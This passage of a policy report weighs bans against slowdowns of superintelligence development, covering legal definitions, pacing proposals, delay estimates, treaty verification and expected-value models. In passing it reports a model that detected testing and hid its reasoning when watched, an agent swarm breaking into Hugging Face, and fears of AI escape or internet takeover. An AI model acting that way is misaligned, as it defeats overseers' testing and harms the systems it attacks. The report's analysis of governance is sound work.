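Persuading leaders that they couldn't control a superintelligence would reduce the danger even without inspections. In the earlier example with ten capable actors, lowering each one's yearly chance of going ahead from 5% to 4% would cut the yearly chance that at least one does from about 40% to about 34%. To achieve this, a campaign would have to reach all ten, and the British and American groups have much less access to Beijing than to Westminster.

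Some people with security policy experience have taken up the argument. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, writes that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, and that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that the shift towards treating AI as a national security issue matters more than whether Parliament passes the ban, because it makes governments more willing to restrict AI at an economic cost.

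It is harder to show that campaigns changed anyone's mind. In December 2025 a British minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that nine months later the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. This is a small shift, and the Hugging Face break-in may explain it better than lobbying does.

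Treating AI as a security matter can also lead governments to pursue superintelligence, since defense ministries buy powerful weapons as well as restrict them. Campaigners have to convince leaders that superintelligence is possible, perhaps soon, and that it would be stronger than any army. A leader who believes this but doubts that superintelligence would be uncontrollable has a new reason to want it first. If governments responded to the campaigns by funding their own projects, the campaigns would have done harm.

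### Can a law define superintelligence?

Critics also object that nobody can say precisely what a ban would forbid. In 2026 the campaigners and their allies proposed at least four definitions. Sobel's bill covers AI that can seriously damage British security by overcoming the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* refers to systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability."

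The American sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The bill as first summarized might therefore have banned a product already on sale. The version they introduced applies to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

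Hernandez (2025), a lawyer who wants a ban to work, makes a more specific criticism in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, objecting to proposals that define the forbidden technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. Such a rule can't reliably take effect until the harm has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. Laws against other dangers apply earlier. Under European data protection law, for example, a regulator can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data.

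Hernandez recommends limits as exact as those in nuclear arms control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For AI, the equivalents might be tests of whether a system can copy itself, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Without clear lines and severe penalties, Hernandez expects companies to treat AI rules the way multinationals treat tax law, obeying the text while avoiding most of its purpose.

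ControlAI's draft answers part of this criticism. The offense depends on what a system can do, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for damage. The prosecutor also would not have to prove that a finished superintelligence existed. If a developer's work materially improves one of the listed skills, the court presumes a substantial risk, though the prosecution must still show that the developer handled that risk unreasonably. Executives who might treat a fine as a business expense would probably not view life imprisonment that way.

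But banning precursors makes the law very broad. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at breaking into it, so ordinary progress in coding could count as a material improvement in hacking. The draft leaves the home secretary to decide what precautions developers must take. It allows thresholds but gives no numbers, and it defines a material improvement as one an expert would consider meaningful. A company facing such a law might avoid work that comes close to breaking it, which is what supporters of a ban want. It might also challenge the law, at least in the United States, where courts can strike down criminal statutes that are too vague.

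Companies can find ways around exact limits. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban listed particular models and features, and manufacturers went on selling similar rifles without those features. Hernandez expects legislators to fall back on limits on computing power, which companies would also find ways around. Unlike the plutonium limit, a limit on computing power also has to fall as training methods improve. The American bill would let the head of the new department adjust its 10^25 threshold every year, so regulators could account for improvements that they know about.

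These difficulties weaken a ban, but there is still a case for one. MIRI's draft treaty shows that negotiators can forbid large training runs without asking a court to decide whether a system is superintelligent. Hernandez also accepts that talk of an "AGI ban" is useful rhetoric because it mobilizes supporters and keeps the risk of extinction on the political agenda. Campaigns can use vaguer terms than a law would, as long as someone eventually writes the law.

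### Do campaigns for a ban displace achievable rules?

Other critics think the campaigns waste attention. Axios summarizes one version of this criticism, which holds that talk of extinction is itself hype for the AI industry and that people should concentrate on the technology's human-scale effects. Britain still has no comprehensive AI law. On this view, a bill that cannot pass takes up limited time that Parliament could have spent on testing, liability or the protection of workers.

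The main groups that support a ban also work on other measures, so this objection is weaker than it would be if they worked only on a ban. ControlAI supported the kill switch amendment alongside its ban. In September, Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked governments to introduce licensing and criminal liability for executives, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and exclude unsafe companies from their markets. Any country could start on these measures by itself.

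An extreme demand can also make a moderate one easier to accept. The British government's response only partly fits this. It refused the ban and expressed interest in narrower measures, but it also rejected the kill switch, which was one of the moderate demands. To show that a ban campaign displaced other rules, critics would need to find a measure that had enough votes to pass until its supporters turned their attention to the ban.

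The alternatives are also harder to achieve than the objection assumes. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard, so American campaigners who gave up on a ban to work for federal licensing would still face a president opposed to their goal.

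## How much time would partial slowdowns buy?

Many of the people who build frontier AI want to be able to slow it down without a ban. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," which had 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not call for an immediate slowdown. They also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

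In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in the pause that the 2023 letter asked for, because studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

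The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Dario Amodei's call for a slower AI race. OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposed principles for a law and announced some steps Anthropic would take without one. Anthropic delayed the start of initial training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making the next one more capable. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company is moving more than a hundred additional technical employees to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*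 (2026).

### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. In the September essay he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies train, test and restrain their models, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

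Only the first reason has much to do with feasibility, and an enforceable treaty that included China would remove it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties, and presumes Amodei would not. Mowshowitz also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would notice if it couldn't. The promise to stop is like that of a laboratory that stays at the frontier and intends to quit in time, so its value depends on how likely Anthropic is to keep it.

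The uncontrollability argument contradicts Amodei's belief that people can build AI safely, and his other two reasons for not stopping depend on that belief. If nobody can control a superintelligence, an authoritarian state that built one first would gain nothing, and any cures would have to come from weaker systems. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has little reason to accept Amodei's case against stopping, but can still want the slowdown he proposes.

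### Ways to set a pace

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. Opponents can therefore attack measures that nobody wants, and supporters can claim benefits that no actual measure would deliver. Leicht warns that if politicians become alarmed before anyone has worked out the details, they will choose a crude measure, such as shutting down a laboratory or two. He distinguishes three kinds of pacing. Speed limits cap how much progress is allowed at a time, input limits restrict the resources used for development, and safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue.

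The main speed limit under discussion is a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build its successor. Amodei wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency extend it. The wait would give human researchers time to study each model before it influenced the next. His version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities," so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. In August, the AI Futures Project, which proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, suggested a longer wait. Under one option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

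Another of their options is an input limit, under which companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on running models for outside users and 25% on safety research. That would leave 5% for everything else, including developing better models. Auditors inside the companies would check these percentages. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so any company that hid other work there would be giving it to its rivals. That way, the auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily.

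Safety gates address the danger most directly. Amodei would let the authorities block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland and colleagues describe a similar system in which independent assessors estimate the risk, and a company has to keep it below a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That figure is only an illustration, but it is lax, since it compounds to about 11% in a year and 70% in ten years.

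The delay from a gate depends on how soon developers can meet its standard. It could range from nothing, if they can meet it immediately, to decades. If the strict impossibility claim is true, an honest and competent assessor would never approve a superintelligence, so the gate would amount to a full halt.

Such assessors are hard to find. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it. The AI Futures Project considers risk limits the best system in principle but prefers limits on compute for now, because judgments of risk are subjective and a government could easily get them wrong.

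### Plan A

The most ambitious proposal is an agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. According to the summary in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, Plan A has four stages.

1. In 2029 the two countries agree to stop developing new models, while people go on using existing ones. By 2030 most other countries have joined them in a consortium.
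2. From 2030 to 2035, AI may advance only to about the level of top human experts.
3. From 2035 to 2039 the cap stays in place while researchers work out how to train trustworthy AI and how to check that they have succeeded.
4. From 2040, governments relax the rules and developers move on to superintelligence, with AIs helping to verify each new generation.

Under Plan A, the deal described in *AI 2040*, nobody may build superintelligence for about ten years, which makes it closer to a temporary ban than to a speed limit. All AI research is public, so governments can see what developers are doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in the post that launched *AI 2040* that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Semafor wrote in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that the plan reads a bit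 like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside.

### How long are the delays?

The day after Amodei's November essay, the AI Futures Project published Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, which used the group's forecasting model to estimate how far each of Amodei's measures would delay certain milestones. One is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and a later one is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table adds the estimates from MIRI's draft treaty and the dates in Plan A.

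| Slowdown | Who has to take part | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one initial training run | One company | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | One company to begin with | About 2 weeks until full automation of AI research, 4 weeks until automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | All frontier companies in a country, by law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two milestones |
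| Pause in the United States alone | The US government | About six months until the nearest Chinese company catches up |
| Pause in the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere | Both governments | A couple of years until another developer catches up |
| Plan A | The United States, China and most other countries | Ten years until superintelligence, if everything goes to plan |

The first three rows give the middle of a wide range of possible delays, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the waiting-period figures are. He generously assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement to a model, however small. The 14-day estimate assumes that developers follow the rule for the whole period in which AI accelerates its own development. If only Anthropic followed it, a rival a few days behind could reach the milestones first.

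A long waiting period can cause only a short delay. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than its predecessor did, and a company must wait 75 days before using each one. The company keeps working with the old model during the wait, and in those 75 days it does what would have taken 62.5 days with the new one, so the wait delays it by 12.5 days. Over five generations, the delays add up to about two months. If each model doubled the speed of research, each wait would cause a delay of 37.5 days. Waiting periods therefore cause more delay as AI takes over more of the research, and each further generation adds another wait. This may be why Lifland's delays are longer for the later milestone.

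In his estimates, full automation of AI research is delayed by about the length of a single waiting period, and the later milestone by up to twice that. If the same proportions held for the nine-month wait that his group suggested in August, it would delay the first milestone by roughly nine months and the second by perhaps a year and a half. That extrapolation deserves little weight, but it suggests that a waiting period would have to be several times longer than Amodei's to provide even the "extra year or two" he hopes for.

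None of these estimates covers limits on compute, but figures in ChinaTalk allow a rough guess. The top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which the think tank IFP estimates gives them a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same lead, each halving would cause a delay of a little over three months. If a law cut the share of computing power that a company uses to develop better models from 40% to 5%, that would be three halvings, or a delay of about ten months. This estimate depends on the past relation between compute and capability still holding when AI does much of the research.

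The estimate for an American pause may be too low, because Chinese companies that reached the present frontier would have no more advanced American work to copy. If they would be 13 or 14 months behind without such work, as ChinaTalk estimates, an American pause might delay more advanced capabilities by about a year.

### Which slowdowns need a treaty?

A company can delay its own training run without anyone else's agreement, but outsiders have to trust its account of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original November date and the delay. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Its October filing to go public had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so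 the blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

Amodei proposes having independent evaluators work inside each company with about as much access as an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, though Mowshowitz says evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised.

Longer slowdowns require competitors to slow down too. Every week that a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If companies agree on a pace among themselves, they may break competition law. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) address that problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, and Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

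A government can solve both problems within its borders. It can impose the same waiting period on every company and send in auditors, without any other country's consent. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already do this with little preparation, though more preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

Whether one country's slowdown also needs a treaty depends largely on how its length compares with the country's lead. Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind. If a 60- to 90-day waiting period delays American companies by two to five months, Chinese companies that ignored it would probably still be behind. A slowdown of several years would give them time to pass the American companies, so the United States would want a treaty and a way to check that China was complying. This is a central disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. Lifland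 reads the November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, but he thinks that would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China.

Amodei's plan includes talks with China. These could cover a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Such a limit would be harder for inspectors to check than a shutdown, because they would have to know which model a company was using for which research.

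### How much cheating can a slowdown survive?

Suppose the leading developer would reach superintelligence in 2030 and the next one in 2031. Both agree to slow down by two years, but the second secretly carries on as before. Superintelligence then arrives in 2031, so the agreement delays it by one year instead of two. A full halt with the same cheating would also have delayed superintelligence by one year, but it would have failed completely at its purpose, which was to prevent anyone from ever building it.

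Part of the difference is only that a slowdown is meant to achieve less. But small violations also do less damage to a slowdown than to a ban. In the 75-day example, a company that secretly waited only 45 days would be delayed by 7.5 days per model instead of 12.5, so most of the delay would remain. An auditor who missed this could catch the company at the next model, but an inspector who missed a successful superintelligence project could not correct the mistake later.

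A cheater also faces more competition during a slowdown than during a full halt. When everyone else has stopped, even a slow secret project gets ahead if it lasts long enough, but during a slowdown it has to advance faster than the legal developers. A hidden site with 10,000 chips might get ahead during a ten-year freeze on AI at the level of human experts, but probably not against companies that have far more chips and are delayed by only a few months.

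This tolerance disappears as the slowdown gets longer. Plan A would have to hold for ten years, and a single well-equipped secret project could make it fail. It therefore needs nearly the same verification as a ban, although it doesn't have to last forever.

### Spending the lead too early

The strongest objection to an American slowdown now is that it would come too early. A developer with a six-month lead can stop for six months at the most dangerous point and study its system before anyone else has one. If American companies use up their lead now, on models that cannot yet do the worst kinds of damage, they will have none left when they need it and will have to choose between rushing and letting a rival go first.

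Strict limits on compute could have this effect. In the example above, cutting the compute used for model development to an eighth would shrink the American advantage from 16 times China's compute to twice. That is a lead of about three months, before counting anything Chinese companies copy. A milder cut, to a quarter, would leave a lead of six or seven months.

ChinaTalk replies that the lead would shrink by less than this suggests, because Chinese companies would also have less to copy. It expects such restrictions to reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies kept developing models at full speed and only delayed their release, the gap might not change much, or might even widen. But that would delay public access to the most capable systems without slowing their development.

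Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and he wants to protect that lead with controls on chip exports. On timing, he argues that current models are already worth studying. The AI Futures Project would go much further and pause at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This plan risks some of the lead for a chance at a much longer delay. It makes sense only if a deal has a reasonable chance, and neither government has shown much interest so far.

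Holding back may cost a company less than it fears. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't treat it as a serious loss.

### Progress saved up during a pause

Progress can also build up during a pause. If governments forbid large training runs but let research continue, developers will keep finding better methods and can use them all at once when the pause ends. At the rates estimated earlier, methods improve three- to sixfold a year, so after a two-year pause a company could train a model on the same chips with the effect of 9 to 36 times as much compute. It would probably have more chips by then, too. Leicht calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position.

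Anthropic's six-week delay may be a small example of a partial slowdown. The AI Futures Project expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company would make up more than nine-tenths of the lost time by the project's estimate.

One remedy is to slow the research too, through limits on compute or a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Another is to lift the pause in steps, which is one reason to combine a pause with a speed limit. Plan A is designed to lift the pause this way, but governments would have to keep enforcing the steps while every developer knew how much it could gain by skipping them.

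Even if all the progress stored up during a pause came at once, superintelligence should arrive no earlier than it would have without the pause, but people would lose the chance to study the systems in between. Suppose developers would normally have produced four generations of models in two years. After a two-year pause, they might go straight from the first to the fifth. Researchers would have had two years with one generation instead of six months with each of four. That could be worse if researchers learn control by seeing how each generation fails and trying again. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days at every generation avoids this problem but adds very little time.

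## Does a slowdown keep any of the value of a full halt?

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence and supporters of a slowdown disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand." Amodei had just argued that one or two more years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the middle position that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

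They disagree mostly about whether research can make superintelligence controllable. If it can't, Miotti is right that a slowdown leaves the danger as large as before. But the slowdown would still have some value, because people would live through the extra years.

### If nobody could ever control it

Suppose the strict impossibility claim is true and a superintelligence would kill everyone soon after it was built. None of these writers calculates what a delay would then be worth compared with a full halt. The simple model below is this report's own, and its inputs are guesses.

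Humanity could also die out for other reasons, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The yearly chance of this is b, for which Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1%, or about 10% over a century. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive now, the options compare as follows.

- A full halt that never fails lasts until something else ends humanity, which takes 1/b years on average, or 1,000 years.
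- A delay of T years keeps a share of that value equal to 1 − e^(−bT). For ten years, this is about 1%.
- A ban has some yearly chance f of failing, which is its ban failure rate. It lasts 1/(f + b) years on average. If f is 5%, this is about 20 years, or 2% of the full halt.

These shares count every future year equally, no matter who is alive then. For someone with 40 years left to live who cares only about those years, a ten-year delay keeps a quarter of the value of a full halt.

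| | Average years before extinction | Share of a full halt, counting all future years | Share for a person with 40 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 1 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Ten-year delay | 10 | 1% | 25% |
| Ban that fails at 5% a year | 20 | 2% | 43% |
| Ban that fails at 1% a year | 91 | 9% | 82% |
| Ban that fails at 0.1% a year | 500 | 50% | 98% |
| Full halt | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

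A ten-year delay is worth as much as a full halt to a person with eight years left to live, and a seventh as much to a child with 70 years left. Discounting the future, like ignoring later generations, raises the share of a halt's value that a delay keeps. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the ten-year delay keeps about 27%.

The ten-year delay is worth the same in all these cases. Counting future generations raises only the value of the full halt, which makes the delay look small by comparison. For eight billion people, ten years is roughly 80 billion years of life. Even the two or three days that forecasters expect from Anthropic's six-week training delay would give them about 55 million years.

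The shares matter when people have to choose which goal to work for. Suppose a campaign could either secure a ten-year delay for certain or gamble on a full halt. If all future years count, the gamble is better whenever it has more than a 1% chance of success, which is the best case for Miotti's position. Someone who cares only about their own remaining 40 years would want a chance of at least 25%.

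The case is much weaker if the ban cannot be enforced. If the ban has a 5% chance of failing each year, the campaign needs about a 50% chance of getting it adopted to be a better bet than the certain ten years. Supporters of a ban therefore have to care a great deal about how well it would work. Cutting the annual failure rate from 5% to 4% adds about five years, but cutting it from 1% to 0.5% adds 76.

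The model's result also depends on b. If other technologies made the world more dangerous and b were 1% a year, a full halt would last only 100 years on average. The ten-year delay would then keep almost 10% of the full halt's value, because the full halt would be worth less.

### If control might be possible

The evidence does not establish the strict claim, so most people who find it plausible should give it a probability below one. A delay then has a second benefit, because researchers might use the time to make superintelligence safer.

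Suppose the strict claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, a superintelligence built today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and each year of research would lower that chance by one percentage point. Suppose also that humanity would last another 1,000 years on average if it survived. A ten-year delay then adds the following.

| Where the gain comes from | Calculation | Expected years |
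|---|---|---|
| Ten more years, if control is impossible | 0.5 × 10 | 5 |
| A safer superintelligence, if control is possible | 0.5 × 10% × 1,000 | 50 |
| Ten more years, if control is possible, less the risk of dying out while waiting | 0.5 × 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 57 |

Most of the gain from a slowdown comes from safety research, even with only a 50% chance that such research can succeed. The extra years alone would matter more than the research only to someone over about 91% confident in the strict claim.

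In this example, humanity could expect 250 years without any delay and 1,000 with a full halt. The delay provides 57 of the 750 years that a full halt would add, or about 8%, compared with 1% when control was certainly impossible. The value of 1,000 years for success may be too low, since a controlled superintelligence could protect people against other dangers. In that case, safety research would be worth even more, and a permanent halt would no longer be the best outcome if control was possible.

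The result is different for someone who cares only about their own 40 years and expects superintelligence to leave their lifespan unchanged. The ten-year delay gives them about nine more years, of which only 1.5 come from safer superintelligence.

These results depend on the assumed rate of progress. At a tenth of a percentage point a year, the benefit from safety research in the table falls to about 5 years, no more than the extra years under the strict claim. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably think even that rate optimistic unless researchers could learn from failures that people survive.

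### How fast could research lower the risk?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out what a slowdown can and can't do about the danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the chance of losing control of AI, per month, as

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S).

F is how capable the most advanced AI is, and Ḟ is how fast that is rising. h(F) is the danger of living with such a system, which adds up over time. k(F)·Ḟ is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

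If developers slow down but learn nothing about safety, they take the same steps over a longer time. The total danger from the steps stays the same, but the danger from living with each system grows because people live with it for longer. In this model, such a slowdown makes catastrophe slightly more likely by the time developers reach a given level of AI.

Gan illustrates the model with an example based on the AI Futures Project's judgments about the 18 months between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The group estimates a 75% chance of losing control during that period at full speed, and about 40% with a limit on risk that takes about an extra year.

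To match those figures, Gan treats the extra time as a 12-month pause at the start and assumes that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, so about 36% remains after a year. Waiting adds little danger because the danger is low at the start. If the year of research produced no safety knowledge, the pause would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 76%.

A fall of 35 percentage points in one year is far more than the one point assumed above. But the figure is based on the AI Futures Project's guesses, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan says the numbers are implications of those judgments, not estimates. The model also covers only the danger before AI outperforms the top experts, on the assumption that an AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. Anyone who accepts an uncontrollability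 argument has reason to reject that assumption, because the argument is about those successors.

In Gan's model, governments may be unable to limit both risk and delay. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable system in the example would be about 57 times as dangerous as the proposed risk limit allows. If developers put all their computing power into safety research, they could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17 months to meet the limit. The example allows 30 months, because a rival would catch up after that. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both limits.

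No government can promise to limit both risk and delay unless it can rule out very unproductive research. The strict claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable is the extreme case, in which research never makes it safe enough. A government that gave this claim serious weight would have to decide in advance whether to break the limit on delay, which could turn the slowdown into a full halt, or break the limit on risk by letting a dangerous system go ahead.

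A laboratory could spend much of a slowdown on safety research without permanently stopping its other work. In one of Gan's policies, a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then uses its growing supply of chips to develop new systems at the original speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The risk of catastrophe is 8%, even if research is only 69% as productive as expected. That risk would be a large improvement on 75%, but it is not much lower than the 10% chance of extinction that MIRI's draft treaty calls unacceptable.

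### What does waiting cost?

If people can control superintelligence, some will die during a delay from diseases it could have cured, and something it could have prevented might wipe out humanity. Carlsmith compares these losses with the benefit of more safety research.

About 60 million of the world's eight billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He calculates that even if a safe superintelligence eliminated both these deaths and the 0.1% yearly risk from other catastrophes, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades.

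The required improvement is smaller still when superintelligence is likely to go wrong. People who die while waiting lose only a chance of a good outcome, so the required improvement is roughly the background risk multiplied by that chance. In the example with even odds on the strict claim, a superintelligence built today has a 25% chance of going well. Waiting a year has to lower the risk by about 0.19 percentage points to make up for ordinary deaths, or 0.025 points to make up for the risk of extinction from other causes. Research lowers the overall risk by half a point a year, so the delay is worthwhile on both counts.

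Carlsmith's argument for waiting has limits. He criticizes advocates who would hold back AI even if the risk were 1% or less, or who would lift restrictions only after something like a formal proof of safety. A total risk of 1% can fall by 0.1 percentage points a year for at most ten years, after which waiting can't reduce it further. He also notes that the world could become more dangerous during a slowdown, for example if existing AI made it easier to create biological weapons.

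### Bostrom's case for a short delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a stronger argument against a long delay. Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse aging.

The paper considers only people who are alive now. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out to about 1,400 years. Suppose that the only choice is between building it immediately and never building it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it gives people more years on average when

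(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

People could also wait for the risk to fall. Bostrom's formula for the expected years of life, if superintelligence arrives after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400). p₀ is the initial risk, and r is how quickly research lowers it. The first part of the formula is the number of years people live while waiting, and the second is the number they gain if they survive the wait and superintelligence goes well. The table shows the waiting times that give the most years in total.

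| How much the risk falls each year | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never build |
| By 1% of its level | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 36 years |
| By 10% of its level | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| By 50% of its level | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

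The best delay is longest when the risk starts high and research makes slow but real progress. Waiting usually gains too little to be worthwhile if research is very slow, and it doesn't have to last long if research is very fast.

Bostrom adds that a pause would probably achieve most after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they fully deploy it. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it for safety work. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point, then pausing for a few months or years. Someone who accepts the conditional claim may think this is the most dangerous time to pause, because the system might already be able to escape.

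The timing advice also depends on when the danger builds up. In Gan's example, three quarters of it comes in the last three months, so an early pause exposes people to little risk. Researchers may learn more from a later pause, but it can't undo what has already gone wrong.

### Who counts, and how much?

Some of Bostrom's figures overstate the harm of waiting. His formula converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to less than 0.8% of the population a year. Most people alive today are not close to death, so a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than the formula implies. This difference can change whether waiting is justified. In the example with even odds on the strict claim, research would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 points a year to justify waiting at Bostrom's death rate, but by only 0.19 points at the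 actual rate. The assumed half point a year is therefore enough at the actual rate but just short of enough at Bostrom's.

The result also depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they discount each year by 3%, a rate Bostrom considers, the highest acceptable risk for building superintelligence without delay is about 44% instead of 97%. In his own results at that rate, people facing a 50% risk that research could not reduce should never build it, unless life afterward would be better as well as longer.

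In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach. He points out that Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, including the many generations that Bostrom's earlier work emphasized. He adds that it mostly measures well-being and ignores what people want. He thinks most people would refuse outright to risk an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a risk, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

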